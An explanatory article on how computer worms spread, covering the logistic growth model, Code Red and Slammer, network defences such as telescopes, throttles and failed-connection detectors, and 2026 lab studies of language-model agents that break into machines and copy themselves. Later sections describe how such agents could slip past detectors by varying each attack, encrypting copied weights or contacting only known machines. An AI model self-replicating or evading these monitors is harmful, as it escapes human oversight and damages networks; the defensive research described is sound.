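# Fast worms and deliberative AI agents: speed of spread, limits on vulnerable hosts, and survival

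## How a computer worm spreads and what limits it

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each infection. A virus in the older sense attaches itself to a file or program and spreads when someone opens it, but a worm can spread without anyone opening anything, as the security specialist Wang Liejun explained to 张 (2026) in *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播*. Worms have spread on the internet since the Morris worm of 1988, and nearly all of them have run fixed code that repeats steps the author wrote in advance. In 2026 researchers built programs that instead use a language model (an AI system that produces text and code) to analyze each machine and devise an attack for it. In tests, these programs spread far more slowly than fixed-code worms, but a single software update does not block every way they can get in.

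Most worms depend on a flaw in software. An exploit is code or a method that uses such a flaw to gain access to a machine, and a patch is a software update that removes the flaw. Such a worm can infect only machines that run the flawed software, lack the patch and can be reached over the network. These machines are the worm's host pool.

### One infection, step by step

A worm spreads in four steps. It finds a machine in its host pool, breaks in, copies itself across and starts the copy, which then looks for more machines to infect. The outbreak's growth depends on how long an infected machine takes to complete these steps.

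Worms usually find targets by scanning, which means contacting many network addresses to see which ones answer and have the flaw. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, uses 32-bit numbers, so there are 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. The simplest worms pick addresses at random, and nearly every scan misses. Zou, Towsley and colleagues (2006), in *Advanced Routing Worm and Its Security Challenges*, calculated the odds for Code Red, a 2001 worm that infected about 360,000 web servers. Each scan had a 360,000 / 2^32, or 0.0000838, chance of reaching a vulnerable machine, or about one hit per 11,930 scans. At ten scans a second, a copy of the worm would need about 20 minutes to find a target. Breaking in, sending a few kilobytes and starting the new copy might then take a second.

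For a fast worm, one with fixed code that finds and infects machines automatically at network speed, the scan rate therefore matters most. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain why this rate can differ so much between worms. Code Red opened a connection to each address and waited for a reply or a time-out, so most of its many parallel threads spent most of their time waiting. Slammer, a worm of January 2003, fitted into a single packet of data that could find a machine, break into it and copy the worm onto it without needing a reply. Each copy sent about 4,000 packets a second on average, limited only by the machine's internet connection.

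### The growth model

The standard equation for how a worm spreads comes from the study of disease. Kermack and McKendrick published it in 1927, and Staniford, Paxson and Weaver arrived at the same equation when they analysed the Code Red worm in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002).

Let N be the number of machines in the host pool and a the share of them that the worm has infected. Let K be the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the very start, when almost the whole pool is still clean. At any moment there are N a infected machines. Each of them makes K hits per hour, but a share a of those hits lands on machines that already carry the worm, which leaves K (1 − a) new infections. Over a short time dt the number of newly infected machines is

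N da = (N a) K (1 − a) dt

and dividing both sides by N dt gives

da/dt = K a (1 − a).

The solution is a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))), where T is the time when the worm has infected half the pool. Its graph is the S-shaped logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first, is steepest at t = T, and flattens as a approaches 1.

For a worm that scans at random, K follows from the odds of a hit. If each infected machine sends s scans per hour, and each scan has a chance of N / 2^32 of landing in the pool, then

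K = s N / 2^32.

Staniford and colleagues checked the model against a simulated worm that sent 10 scans a second into a pool of 300,000 machines. The formula gives a K of about 2.5 per hour, and the curve fitted to their simulation had a K of 2.6.

While a is small, the factor (1 − a) is close to 1 and the equation reduces to da/dt = K a, which is exponential growth. During this early phase, the number of infected machines has a doubling time of ln 2 / K, or about 0.69 / K.

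A hypothetical worm has a host pool of 200,000 machines, and each infected machine sends 20 scans a second, or 72,000 an hour. About one scan in 21,500 reaches the pool, so K is 3.35 per hour and the doubling time is a little over 12 minutes. Starting from a single machine, the worm infects 1 percent of the pool, or 2,000 machines, in about 2 hours 16 minutes. It reaches half the pool after 3 hours 38 minutes and 99 percent after 5 hours, so nearly half of the total time is spent infecting the first 2,000 machines. An attacker who had collected addresses beforehand and could start with 10,000 infected machines would reach half the pool in 53 minutes with the same K.

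Patching leaves a worm fewer machines to infect and, because N appears in the formula for K, also slows its spread. If the owners of half those 200,000 machines had installed the patch before the worm's release, the worm would have had half as many machines to infect and would have taken 25 minutes to double instead of 12. The formula divides by the number of addresses, so a larger address space also slows a worm. Under IPv6, the newer address system, a single network of the smallest standard size has 2^64 addresses. Zou and colleagues calculated that a randomly scanning worm would need 40 years to infect half of a million vulnerable machines in such a network, starting with 1,000 infected machines and with each infected machine making 100,000 scans a second.

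The formula for K accounts only for the time spent searching. It treats breaking in, copying and starting as instantaneous, which is reasonable if they take much less time than one doubling. *Modeling the Spread of Active Worms*, by Chen, Gao and Kwiat, presents a model in which a machine cannot infect others until its own infection is complete. With a million machines and 100 scans a second, the spread slowed as the time to complete an infection rose from one second to 30 and then to 60. At that scan rate the formula gives a doubling time of about 30 seconds, so a 30-second infection takes as long as a doubling. When the delay is far longer than the search, the delay largely determines the doubling time. A program that works on one target at a time, never fails and takes an hour over each will double its numbers once an hour, however fast it can scan.

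The model's other simplifications matter more for some worms than for others. Staniford and colleagues list most of them: the pool stays the same size, K is the same for every infected machine whatever its connection, targets are random, no firewalls block the worm, and infected machines stay infected. Rohloff and Basar add that the equation is deterministic but scanning is random, so two worms with the same K can produce different outbreaks. Chance has the most effect at the start. In the invented example, the first machine takes 18 minutes on average to make its first hit, but it could easily take five or fifty, which would shift the whole curve earlier or later.

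### What ends growth

In the equation, growth stops only at saturation, when almost the whole host pool is infected. As a rises, a larger share of scans reach machines that already carry the worm, and the factor (1 − a) reduces the growth rate towards zero.

Congestion can slow a worm before it runs short of vulnerable hosts, because every scan uses network capacity and an aggressive worm can use it up. Slammer followed the logistic curve closely until about three minutes after its release, when its own traffic filled the networks it was crossing. Moore and colleagues describe how each new copy then had to compete with existing ones for bandwidth and so added less to the total.

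The removal rate is the share of infected machines that people clean, patch or disconnect per unit of time. A patched machine leaves the host pool for good, but if the owner only restarts it or deletes the worm, it returns to the pool and can catch the worm again. The infected population stops growing when removals equal new infections, and shrinks when removals exceed them.

The equation above has no term for removal, so *a* can only rise, and a worm that has infected every vulnerable host stays on them forever. The equation gives the same curve for a worm that vanishes within a day and for one that is still around years later.

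### Agents that work out each attack

A deliberative agent is a program that uses a language model to study each target and decide how to act on it. Like any worm, it has to find a machine, break in, copy itself and start the copy, but it spends its time on different steps. Before it can break in, it has to run the model repeatedly (running a trained model to produce output is called inference) to examine the machine, form a plan, try it and revise it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released such an agent into an isolated test network of 33 machines. Each target took hundreds of calls to the model, and the agent needed about five days to reach half the network.

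Copying can be slow too, because the agent may have to copy its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which often take up many gigabytes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Palisade Research in which an agent broke into a machine and installed a full copy of itself, which then attacked the next machine, and so on through three machines. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per infection. The test conditions favoured a fast time, because the experimenters had set the address of each next target in advance, so the agent did not have to search, and each target had one easy flaw and no defences.

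At 54 minutes per target, a deliberative agent is more than ten million times slower than Slammer, which took a quarter of a millisecond per scan. The difference in growth is much smaller, because a random scan almost never finds a vulnerable machine. If every copy of the agent could keep up the pace of that chain, the number of infected machines would double about every 54 minutes. Moore and colleagues put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, and Slammer was roughly a hundred times faster than Code Red. Under ideal conditions, then, the agent would spread somewhat more slowly than Code Red and far more slowly than Slammer. The five days in the test network of Guan and colleagues suggest that it would rarely find conditions that good.

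An agent takes more time than a fast worm, but it has a different kind of host pool. A fast worm's pool is fixed at release by the exploits it carries, and each patch then shrinks it. An agent's pool includes any machine with a weakness the agent can find and use, such as a software flaw, a wrong setting or a default password. This pool can grow after release. The agent in the 33-machine network used published descriptions to exploit flaws that had become public only after its model was trained. An attack on a given machine may also fail and a later attempt by another copy succeed, so N in the growth equation is no longer a simple count.

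Unlike Slammer, which was only 404 bytes, the agent depends on a machine that can run its model, and this limits its spread. Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, but it still needed a powerful graphics processor. Copies on machines without one had to send their requests to a machine that had one. All of this evidence comes from laboratories. 张 reported that in October 2026 the AI company Anthropic acknowledged that no complete malicious program that replicates this way had yet appeared.

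"Prompt worms" are texts that copy themselves between AI assistants by getting each assistant to store them and pass them on. Zha and Wang (2026) demonstrated this in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* without using any conventional software flaw. Deliberative agents differ from prompt worms because they use a language model to carry out the attack rather than infecting one.

### Speed and persistence

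The growth model describes how fast a worm spreads, using K or the doubling time. It does not describe persistence, which is how long a population of infected machines lasts, regardless of what happens to any one machine. Faster spread does not necessarily mean longer persistence, since a worm that doubles every ten seconds could be gone in a week and one that doubles once a month could last for years.

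There may be a tradeoff between a worm's speed and its persistence. Heavy scanning raises K, but it also makes every infected machine conspicuous. Staniford and colleagues described a hypothetical "contagion" worm that would never scan and would spread only through ordinary traffic between machines. They expected it to spread much more slowly than a scanning worm and to be much harder to detect. Deliberation might also help a worm survive longer, by giving it a pool of hosts that no single patch can eliminate. But an agent that needs days to cross a network also gives defenders days to respond.

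## Code Red and Slammer: fast saturation, then decline

Code Red (July 2001) and Slammer (January 2003) are the two fast worms whose spread researchers measured most closely. Code Red infected most of the machines vulnerable to it in about half a day, and Slammer did so in about ten minutes. Both then declined, although a few machines kept sending out Slammer for at least eight years. Microsoft had released a patch for each flaw before the worm appeared, so the vulnerable machines were those whose owners had not installed it.

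### Code Red

In June 2001 the security company eEye published a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because of a fault in how it picked addresses. A computer calculates "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Each copy of the worm ran about a hundred threads, or parallel strands of the program, and each thread's seed was the same in every copy. Staniford and colleagues explain that all copies therefore worked through the same hundred lists of addresses. A new copy began by contacting machines that earlier copies had already infected or failed to infect, so the number of infected machines grew linearly instead of exponentially.

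The Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis (CAIDA), a research group in San Diego, could observe this because it monitored a block of about 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses. The block contained no vulnerable machines, and unexpected traffic to it came mostly from scanning. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reports that machines infected with the first version all contacted the same 23 addresses in the block.

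At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a second version began to spread, with a different seed for each copy. It exploited the same flaw as the first and, according to CAIDA, shared almost all of its code. It infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, and more than 2,000 a minute at its peak (Moore and Shannon, 2001, *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*).

The worm's author had programmed it to spread only from the 1st to the 19th of each month and then to flood the White House website with traffic. At midnight UTC on 20 July it stopped spreading, with few machines left to infect. Staniford and colleagues found that its scanning traffic had stopped rising a few hours earlier. Moore and Shannon thought the worm would have infected more machines if it had continued, but at a falling rate.

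### Slammer

Slammer used a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and in a smaller edition that other programs could include. Microsoft had released the patch six months earlier. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) explains that the worm could infect only unpatched machines that were listening on port 1434 (the port number determines which program receives a packet), and some programs with the smaller edition did not listen on that port.

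The Slammer outbreak began shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. After about three minutes, the worm's copies were together sending more than 55 million scans a second. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they treat as a minimum because they could monitor only a small part of the address space.

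Slammer's author, like Code Red's, made mistakes in generating random numbers. Each copy of the worm calculated its next address from the last one by multiplying and adding, and two errors in the addition confined it to a short cycle that left out large parts of the internet. But each copy took its seed from the number of milliseconds since its machine had started, so different copies entered different cycles and together they covered every address. The errors did little to slow the worm. They mainly made infected machines harder to count, because a copy whose cycle missed the monitored networks never showed up there.

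### Waiting for replies

Code Red's threads spent most of their time waiting because the worm spread over TCP, a protocol in which two machines exchange opening messages before they send any data. Moore, Shannon and claffy observed about 11 scans a second from each infected machine. Staniford and colleagues count 99 scanning threads in each copy, so each thread tried one address about every nine seconds. Such a worm is latency-limited, meaning that network delays limit how fast it spreads. More threads would have helped, but Moore and colleagues note that an operating system can run only a limited number efficiently.

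Slammer was bandwidth-limited. It spread over UDP, which requires no opening exchange, so only the capacity of a machine's connection limited how fast it could send copies. Each copy was a 404-byte packet, or 3,232 bits, so a connection of 100 million bits a second could carry about 31,000 packets a second. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 a second. Early on, infected machines averaged about 4,000 a second, about 360 times Code Red's rate.

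Congestion kept Slammer from scanning at that rate for long. At 4,000 scans a second each, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million scans a second, but the actual peak was less than a fifth of that.

### Scan rates and doubling times

The growth model's formula, K = s N / 2^32, converts these scan rates into growth rates. For Code Red, 11 scans a second (39,600 an hour) and a pool of 359,000 machines give a K of 3.3 per hour, or a doubling time of 12.6 minutes. For Slammer, 4,000 scans a second and a pool of 75,000 give a K of 4.2 per minute, or a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. Slammer's K is about 76 times Code Red's because it scanned far faster, even though it had only about a fifth as many machines to find.

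Researchers also estimated K by fitting the logistic curve to recorded traffic. Staniford and colleagues obtained 1.8 per hour for Code Red. Moore and colleagues estimated 7 ± 1 per minute for Slammer, and the curve in *Inside the Slammer Worm* has a K of 6.7.

| | Code Red, 19 July 2001 | Slammer, 25 January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per second per infected machine | 11 | 4,000 |
| Machines counted | 359,000 | 75,000 |
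| K from the formula | 3.3 per hour | 4.2 per minute |
| Doubling time from the formula | 12.6 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
| K fitted to traffic | 1.8 per hour | 6.7 to 7 per minute |
| Doubling time from the fitted K | 23 minutes | about 6 seconds |
| Doubling time as published | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |

For both worms, the published doubling time is longer than the fitted K implies. Doubling time is ln 2 / K, so a K of 7 per minute means doubling about every 6 seconds. Moore and colleagues call 7 infections a minute "equivalent" to a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. They may have divided 60 seconds by 7, which gives 8.6. That is the average time one machine takes to infect another, but the population doubles sooner because each new copy starts infecting machines at once. The same mistake would explain Code Red's published doubling time of 37 minutes, since one infection every 37 minutes is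 a K of 1.6 per hour, close to the 1.8 that Staniford and colleagues fitted.

The timing of the Code Red outbreak also supports the shorter doubling time. A worm that starts from one machine with a K of 1.8 per hour takes 7.1 hours to reach half of a pool of 359,000. Code Red started at about 10:00 UTC, and the fitted curve passes the halfway mark about seven hours later, at 16:54. If the worm had doubled every 37 minutes, it would have taken 11 hours to reach half the pool, unless its author had released it from about 150 machines at once.

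The formula overestimates Code Red's speed by nearly a factor of two. One likely reason is that 359,000 is a total for the whole day, and many of those machines were on for only part of it. At 11 scans a second, a K of 1.8 per hour corresponds to about 195,000 machines online at once. For Slammer the formula gives too low a K, which suggests that there were more vulnerable machines than the 75,000 counted. A K of 7 per minute would need about 125,000, and Moore and colleagues allowed that the true number might be considerably more than 75,000.

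### Speed and the size of the pool

Slammer spread about a hundred times faster than Code Red but probably infected fewer machines. It could infect only the unpatched database servers it could reach over the network, and scanning faster did not add any. The two versions of Code Red also spread at different speeds through the same pool of vulnerable machines. The first was slower only because its copies kept trying the same addresses.

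A third worm, CodeRedII, used the same flaw in August 2001. It was a new program that ran at least 300 threads and mostly tried addresses close to its own, where it was more likely to find similar machines. Moore, Shannon and claffy did not expect the number of machines scanning their network to rise when it appeared, because it drew on the same pool of vulnerable machines as Code Red, and they saw no rise. Their monitor could not tell the two worms apart, so machines may have switched from one to the other without changing the total.

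Speed helped Slammer infect nearly all vulnerable machines before anyone could intervene. It also makes smaller pools of vulnerable machines worth attacking. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect 20,000 such machines in under an hour, whereas earlier worms would have had trouble finding so few.

### Code Red's return and the patching survey

When Code Red stopped spreading on 20 July, a few machines with wrong clocks kept scanning. Staniford and colleagues think these machines kept the worm alive until 1 August, when its code allowed every copy to spread again. On 30 July, the US government's National Infrastructure Protection Center and several industry groups held a press conference to warn of the renewed spread (Microsoft, *Government and Industry Groups Warn "Code Red" Internet Worm Ready for Serious Strike*, 2001). The worm was easy to remove. Rhodes told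 a congressional subcommittee that the patch closed the hole and a restart cleared the worm (*Information Security*, 2001).

Every day from 24 July to 28 August, CAIDA's researchers picked 10,000 addresses at random from the 359,000 infected on 19 July and checked which version of the web server each was running and whether it had the patch. In the last week of July, the patched share rose by an average of only 1.5 percent a day, despite heavy news coverage. After the worm came back on 1 August, the share rose from 32 to 64 percent. Moore, Shannon and colleagues report in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) that most machines had the patch after sixteen days (about 4 August, if they were counting from the outbreak) and that thousands still lacked it after six weeks.

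The alarm sped up removal, but the warnings alone had little effect. Most of the speedup came once the worm was spreading again and owners could see it in their own networks.

Patching also varied widely between groups. By 14 August, about 66 percent of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60 percent of those in the United States had the patch, against 20 percent in South Korea, 15 percent in Taiwan and 13 percent in China. Moore, Shannon and claffy blame poor communication with countries where English is not the main language, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Germany reached 56 percent and Australia only 37. The rate was 81 percent in the .edu domain, 56 percent in .com and 51 percent in .net. Home users patched much less. At home.com, a broadband provider, 44 percent of the addresses surveyed had an unpatched server and 5 percent a patched one, and most of the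 others refused the connection or did not answer. An address may not have answered because someone had turned off the web server, the provider blocked web traffic or the computer was off, so the survey cannot show everything that people did to remove the worm.

The outbreak of 1 August gives another measure of how far the pool had shrunk. By midnight CAIDA had counted about 275,000 infected addresses, 23 percent fewer than on 19 July. The worm infected at most about 500 machines a minute, compared with 2,000 in July. Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of 0.7 per hour, a doubling time of 59 minutes instead of 23. Since the code had not changed, they concluded that the pool was a little under 40 percent of its former size. That fall is much larger than the 23 percent drop in infected addresses or the 32 percent patched. Part of the gap may come from providers that blocked web traffic to and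 from their customers. Blocking lowers K because fewer scans get through, but it leaves the machines unpatched.

### Changing addresses and daily reinfection

These counts are of addresses, which are a poor measure of the number of machines over periods longer than a day. Many providers give a customer a different address each session, so one infected computer can appear under many addresses. Between 2 and 16 August, CAIDA saw the worm come from two million addresses, but from no more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. To check whether two million machines had been infected, Moore, Shannon and claffy took small blocks of neighbouring addresses and compared the total number of infected addresses in each over the two weeks with the largest number active within any two hours. The two figures matched in some blocks, but in many more the total was higher, by as much as fifteen times, which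 is what changing addresses would produce. Home and office routers lower the count, because several computers behind one router share an address.

The counts of infected machines over shorter periods also followed the working day, rising sharply at around 8 a.m. local time and falling in the afternoon and evening. Moore, Shannon and claffy suspect that many of these machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server and switched them off when they went home.

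Code Red existed only in a machine's memory, so switching off the machine removed it. A computer that was switched off overnight and was scanning again the next day must have been reinfected. The infected population therefore persisted for weeks in August even though many infections lasted less than a working day.

Code Red came back every month after August 2001, whereas CodeRedII stopped on 1 October, as programmed. Staniford and colleagues reported in 2002 that Code Red was gaining strength from month to month, but they could not say why.

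### Blocking and restarting against Slammer

People noticed Slammer almost at once because it disrupted the networks it ran on. John Kristoff, then a network operator at DePaul University, writes in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that a handful of infected machines filled the university's entire internet connection. Network operators almost immediately began telling each other to block traffic to port 1434, and many sites had done so within an hour. Blocking the port caused little disruption, since few essential services used it. Moore and colleagues point out that if the flaw had been in ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic might have done more harm than the worm.

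By the time the first sites began blocking Slammer, it had infected almost every vulnerable machine, so the filters reduced the congestion but not the number infected. They did keep many machines from being reinfected.

That mattered because Slammer, like Code Red, existed only in memory. Restarting a server would remove the worm, but an unprotected server would probably catch it again quickly, according to an alert that AusCERT redistributed. At the peak rate of 55 million scans a second, the copies together sent as many scans as there are IPv4 addresses every 78 seconds. An unpatched, unfiltered server that came back online at that moment would on average have stayed clean for little more than a minute. Once most networks had filters, administrators had time to restart a server and install the patch.

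The congestion also helped people find infected servers. An infected server sent packets at the full speed of its connection, and on many networks nobody could work until someone had disconnected it. Moore and colleagues judged that if Slammer had stopped scanning after ten minutes, it would have taken hours or days to identify the attack, and the owners of many infected machines might never have found out. The worm would have stayed on more than 75,000 machines, ready for later use. But it was held only in memory and would have disappeared from each machine at the next restart, so to last longer it would also have needed to save itself to disk.

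### Slammer's long tail

Removal was fast but incomplete. *Take Back Wednesday* (Ullrich, 2016) reports that in 2003 and 2004 the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects firewall logs from volunteers, still saw 20,000 to 30,000 addresses a day scanning port 1434. Slammer was still among the most frequent causes of security alerts in October 2010, when Liston began a campaign to clean up the remaining infected machines in *Cyber Security Awareness Month Activity* (2010).

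In March 2011, most of this traffic disappeared within days. Shortt's *Port 1434* (2011) gives the center's daily figures as about 61,000 recorded packets from 140 addresses on 8 March and about 1,400 from 49 addresses on 11 March. Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer* (2011) describes a similar fall, from 711 infected machines in almost 50 countries on 8 March to 296 in 18 countries on 12 March.

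Nobody has established the cause. Kaspersky rejected the earthquake in Japan on 11 March as an explanation, since Japan accounted for very little of the traffic. None of the patches Microsoft released that week concerned SQL Server, and no single provider could have blocked the port in so many countries. In both sets of figures, the number of packets fell much more steeply than the number of senders, which suggests that a few well-connected machines had produced most of the traffic. A reader of Shortt's post reported that one address had sent two thirds of the Slammer traffic in the reader's own logs. If a few machines did produce most of the traffic, much of the fall could have come from a small number of owners cleaning or disconnecting their servers.

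The security company Check Point reported a "massive surge" in Slammer attacks between 28 November and 4 December 2016, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). In the same week, Ullrich counted only about 50 addresses a day scanning the port, and could not tell whether they belonged to infected machines or to researchers. Ullrich said a couple of surviving copies would be enough to infect new systems as they came online.

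For Slammer's twentieth anniversary, in January 2023, Kristoff recorded traffic on about 300 machines around the world for several weeks and received no Slammer packets. A copy scanning at the 2003 average of 4,000 addresses a second would reach one of 300 random addresses about once an hour, so probably no copy was still running at that speed on the open internet. A copy could still survive on a private network or behind a filter. Many of the filters from 2003 are still in place, and Kristoff found that Northwestern University's network was still blocking port 1434.

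## Network defences against fast scanning, and what slow spread escapes

Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine before anyone could block it, so researchers began to design defences that respond automatically. Most of the defences published between 2002 and 2004 detect side effects of scanning, such as probes to addresses where no machine exists, a burst of new connections or a run of failed ones. A program that spreads slowly, and only to machines whose addresses it already has, produces few of these signals.

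### Network telescopes

A network telescope records traffic sent to a range of IP addresses that no machines use. During Code Red, CAIDA monitored one covering 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses. Besides scans, a telescope receives packets from misconfigured machines and replies from the victims of attacks that use forged return addresses.

If a program picks addresses at random, each probe has a chance p = 1/256 of reaching the telescope. The chance that at least one of n probes reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the first hit takes 1/p = 256 probes on average. But the wait varies widely. The chance of a hit is 63 percent within 256 probes and 95 percent within 765. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) applies this to a machine sending ten probes a second, like those infected with Code Red. The same formula gives the other waits.

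| Program | New addresses contacted | Average wait for first hit | Wait for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 4,000 a second, random | 0.06 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Code Red | 10 a second, random | 26 seconds | 77 seconds |
| Slow random scanner | 1 a minute, random | 4 hours 16 minutes | 12 hours 45 minutes |
| Program that contacts only machines it knows | none at random | no hit | no hit |

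Scanning slowly is not enough to hide a worm from a telescope, because it delays the worm's search for victims as much as it delays detection. With as many vulnerable machines as Code Red had, one random probe in 11,930 reaches one of them, so the telescope receives about 47 probes for every machine the worm finds, at any speed. At one connection a minute, the worm would take more than eight days to find its first victim.

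Recognizing the slow scanner is harder than recording it, because a single stray packet could be an error. Analysts usually want several from the same source, and five would take this scanner 21 hours on average. With a smaller telescope of 65,536 addresses instead of 16.8 million, the average wait for a first packet rises to 1.8 hours for Code Red and 45 days for the slow scanner. IPv4 addresses have become scarce, and in *Through a Smaller Lens*, Degen, Kempen and colleagues repeat parts of a ten-year-old study to find out what researchers can still learn from smaller telescopes.

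### The virus throttle

*Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed limiting how fast a machine can contact new machines. An infected machine tries to reach as many different machines as it can, whereas a normal one makes fewer connections, often to machines it contacted recently. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle that keeps a list of five recently contacted addresses and lets connections to them through at once. Other connections wait in a queue, and each second the throttle releases those to one address. Once 100 connections are waiting, it blocks all new ones.

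A program that tries r new addresses a second lengthens the queue by r − 1 each second, so the throttle should stop it after about 100 / (r − 1) seconds. For a test worm that tried 20 addresses a second, the expected time was 5.3 seconds and the measured time was 5.44. Five connections got out in that time. The throttle stopped Nimda, a worm of September 2001 that spread by several routes, in a quarter of a second, and Slammer in 0.02 seconds. If a program tries one new address a second or fewer, the queue doesn't grow, so the throttle never blocks it.

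Researchers who ran the throttle on their own machines reported no problems, and a simulation using recorded office traffic produced no false alarms, though Twycross and Williamson call these results preliminary. A throttle protects other machines, not the one it runs on, so it helps little unless most machines have one. Without throttles, Nimda reached all the machines on a network of 16 in just over 20 minutes, and throttles on a quarter or half of them made little difference. With throttles on three quarters, it reached about half the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it did not spread.

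### How fast a quarantine has to be

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues assumed that a worm detector existed and simulated how soon it would have to act. They compared blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from a machine known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks any packet that contains the worm's code. To hold Code Red to 1 percent of vulnerable machines for a day, blacklisting had to begin within 20 minutes of each machine's infection, and filtering within two hours of the first infection.

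The 20-minute limit follows from the growth model, since one copy of Code Red took about 20 minutes to find a victim. If defenders isolate each copy sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other machine on average and the outbreak dies out. The condition is K R < 1, where K is the rate at which one copy infects other machines and R is the defenders' reaction time. Slammer's K of about 7 per minute would have left them less than nine seconds. An agent would leave them as much time as it takes per infection, which was 54 minutes in Palisade's chain of three machines and could be a day for a slower agent. Slow spread gives defenders much more time, but this helps only if they can detect each infected machine.

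These limits also depend on every network taking part. In a simulation where only the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic, they covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but a worm making 100 scans a second could still infect 18 percent of vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted. The simulations did not include false alarms, but Moore and colleagues note that blacklisting a healthy machine by mistake would cut it off.

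### Counting failed connections

In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) measure how often a source's first connection to each machine fails. Ordinary users mostly contact machines that exist and offer the service they want, but a scanner has to guess which machines do, so most of its attempts fail.

Their method, threshold random walk, keeps a score for each source. The score is the probability of the source's record of successful and failed connections if it is a scanner, divided by the probability of the same record if it is harmless. Their tests used an assumed success rate for first contacts of 80 percent for harmless sources and 20 percent for scanners. Each failure then multiplies the score by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each success divides it by 4. The score starts at 1. The detector labels the source a scanner if the score reaches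 99 and harmless if it falls to 1/99. These thresholds were chosen to catch 99 percent of scanners while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless sources. Three failures in a row bring the score to 64 and a fourth brings it to 256, so four are enough to identify a scanner. If one of the early attempts succeeds, the detector needs six attempts in all.

In a day of traffic at two research laboratories, the method flagged all 129 scanners that the existing system had found, usually after four or five attempts instead of 20. At one laboratory it wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless sources, mostly web crawlers and proxies, and at the other none of 96. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because Jung and colleagues sorted unlabelled sources into harmless and suspect by their share of failed connections, which they acknowledge is nearly circular. The detector could not classify 11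 of 83 machines infected with web worms, because they had contacted too few addresses.

Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, simplified the method so that network hardware could isolate infected machines inside an organization. Their version subtracts a machine's successful connections from its failed ones and blocks the machine when the difference reaches about 10. It removes one failure a minute to allow for occasional harmless failures. In a 72-minute recording of traffic from a laboratory with 6,000 machines, three machines passed that limit, all for apparently harmless reasons.

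A worm that causes no more than one failure a minute stays below the limit. Weaver and colleagues considered such a worm in a network of 65,536 addresses with 256 vulnerable machines. If the worm aimed half its scans at that network, each copy would find a victim about every 8.5 hours, which they thought slow enough for people to notice the worm. At one scan a second, the rate the virus throttle allows, each copy would find one about every 8.5 minutes.

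The original method has no such speed limit, because it counts attempts and ignores the time between them. But it relies on failed connections, and a program that contacts only machines it knows to be running might make none. After four successful connections, the detector would label it harmless.

### Extracting signatures automatically

*Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) describes EarlyBird, a system that ran on part of a university network for eight months. It examines the content of packets and ignores failed connections. Copies of a worm usually share some code, so the same string of bytes travels from many machines to many others. EarlyBird first picks out strings that appear at least three times within a minute. If one of these strings is then sent from 30 different sources and to 30 different destinations, the system reports it as a signature that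 filters can block.

It found Slammer's signature within five seconds. With a threshold of two sources and two destinations, it needed one second but reported about a hundred times as many strings, most of them probably harmless. Even with a threshold of 30, standard mail and web headers, spam and popular files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, caused false alarms. The researchers used a list of exceptions to exclude recurring false alarms, but spam was harder to exclude because some worms also spread by email.

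EarlyBird also detected a much quieter worm, Kibvu.B, in May 2004. The worm reached the threshold after 40 minutes and 37 infection attempts. Counting sources and destinations therefore depends less on a worm's speed than the throttle does, as long as the system stores its records of them for long enough (several hours in this case).

A deliberative agent could avoid this test by writing a different attack for each target, leaving no shared string to find. If it copies its model weights, it sends many gigabytes of identical data each time, though encryption would disguise the repetition. An agent attacking a single office network might also never reach 30 destinations.

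### The contagion worm

The "contagion" worm that Staniford and colleagues described in 2002 would produce almost none of these signals, because it never searches for targets. In their first example, the worm carries one exploit for web servers and another for browsers. When someone visits an infected server, the worm infects that person's computer, which then infects the servers of other sites the person visits. The person would have made these connections anyway, and they only carry more data than usual.

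File-sharing networks would suit such a worm better. Each machine acts as both client and server, usually with the same software, so one exploit might be enough. Staniford and colleagues estimated the worm's reach from a record of KaZaA and related traffic at a large university in November 2001. That month, 5,800 university addresses exchanged data with 9 million outside addresses. A worm that started on all 5,800 could therefore have reached about 9 million machines in a month, 25 times as many as Code Red, even if none of the newly infected machines passed it on. Because those machines would pass it on, the researchers expected faster spread and argued that the worm could take over more than 10 million machines.

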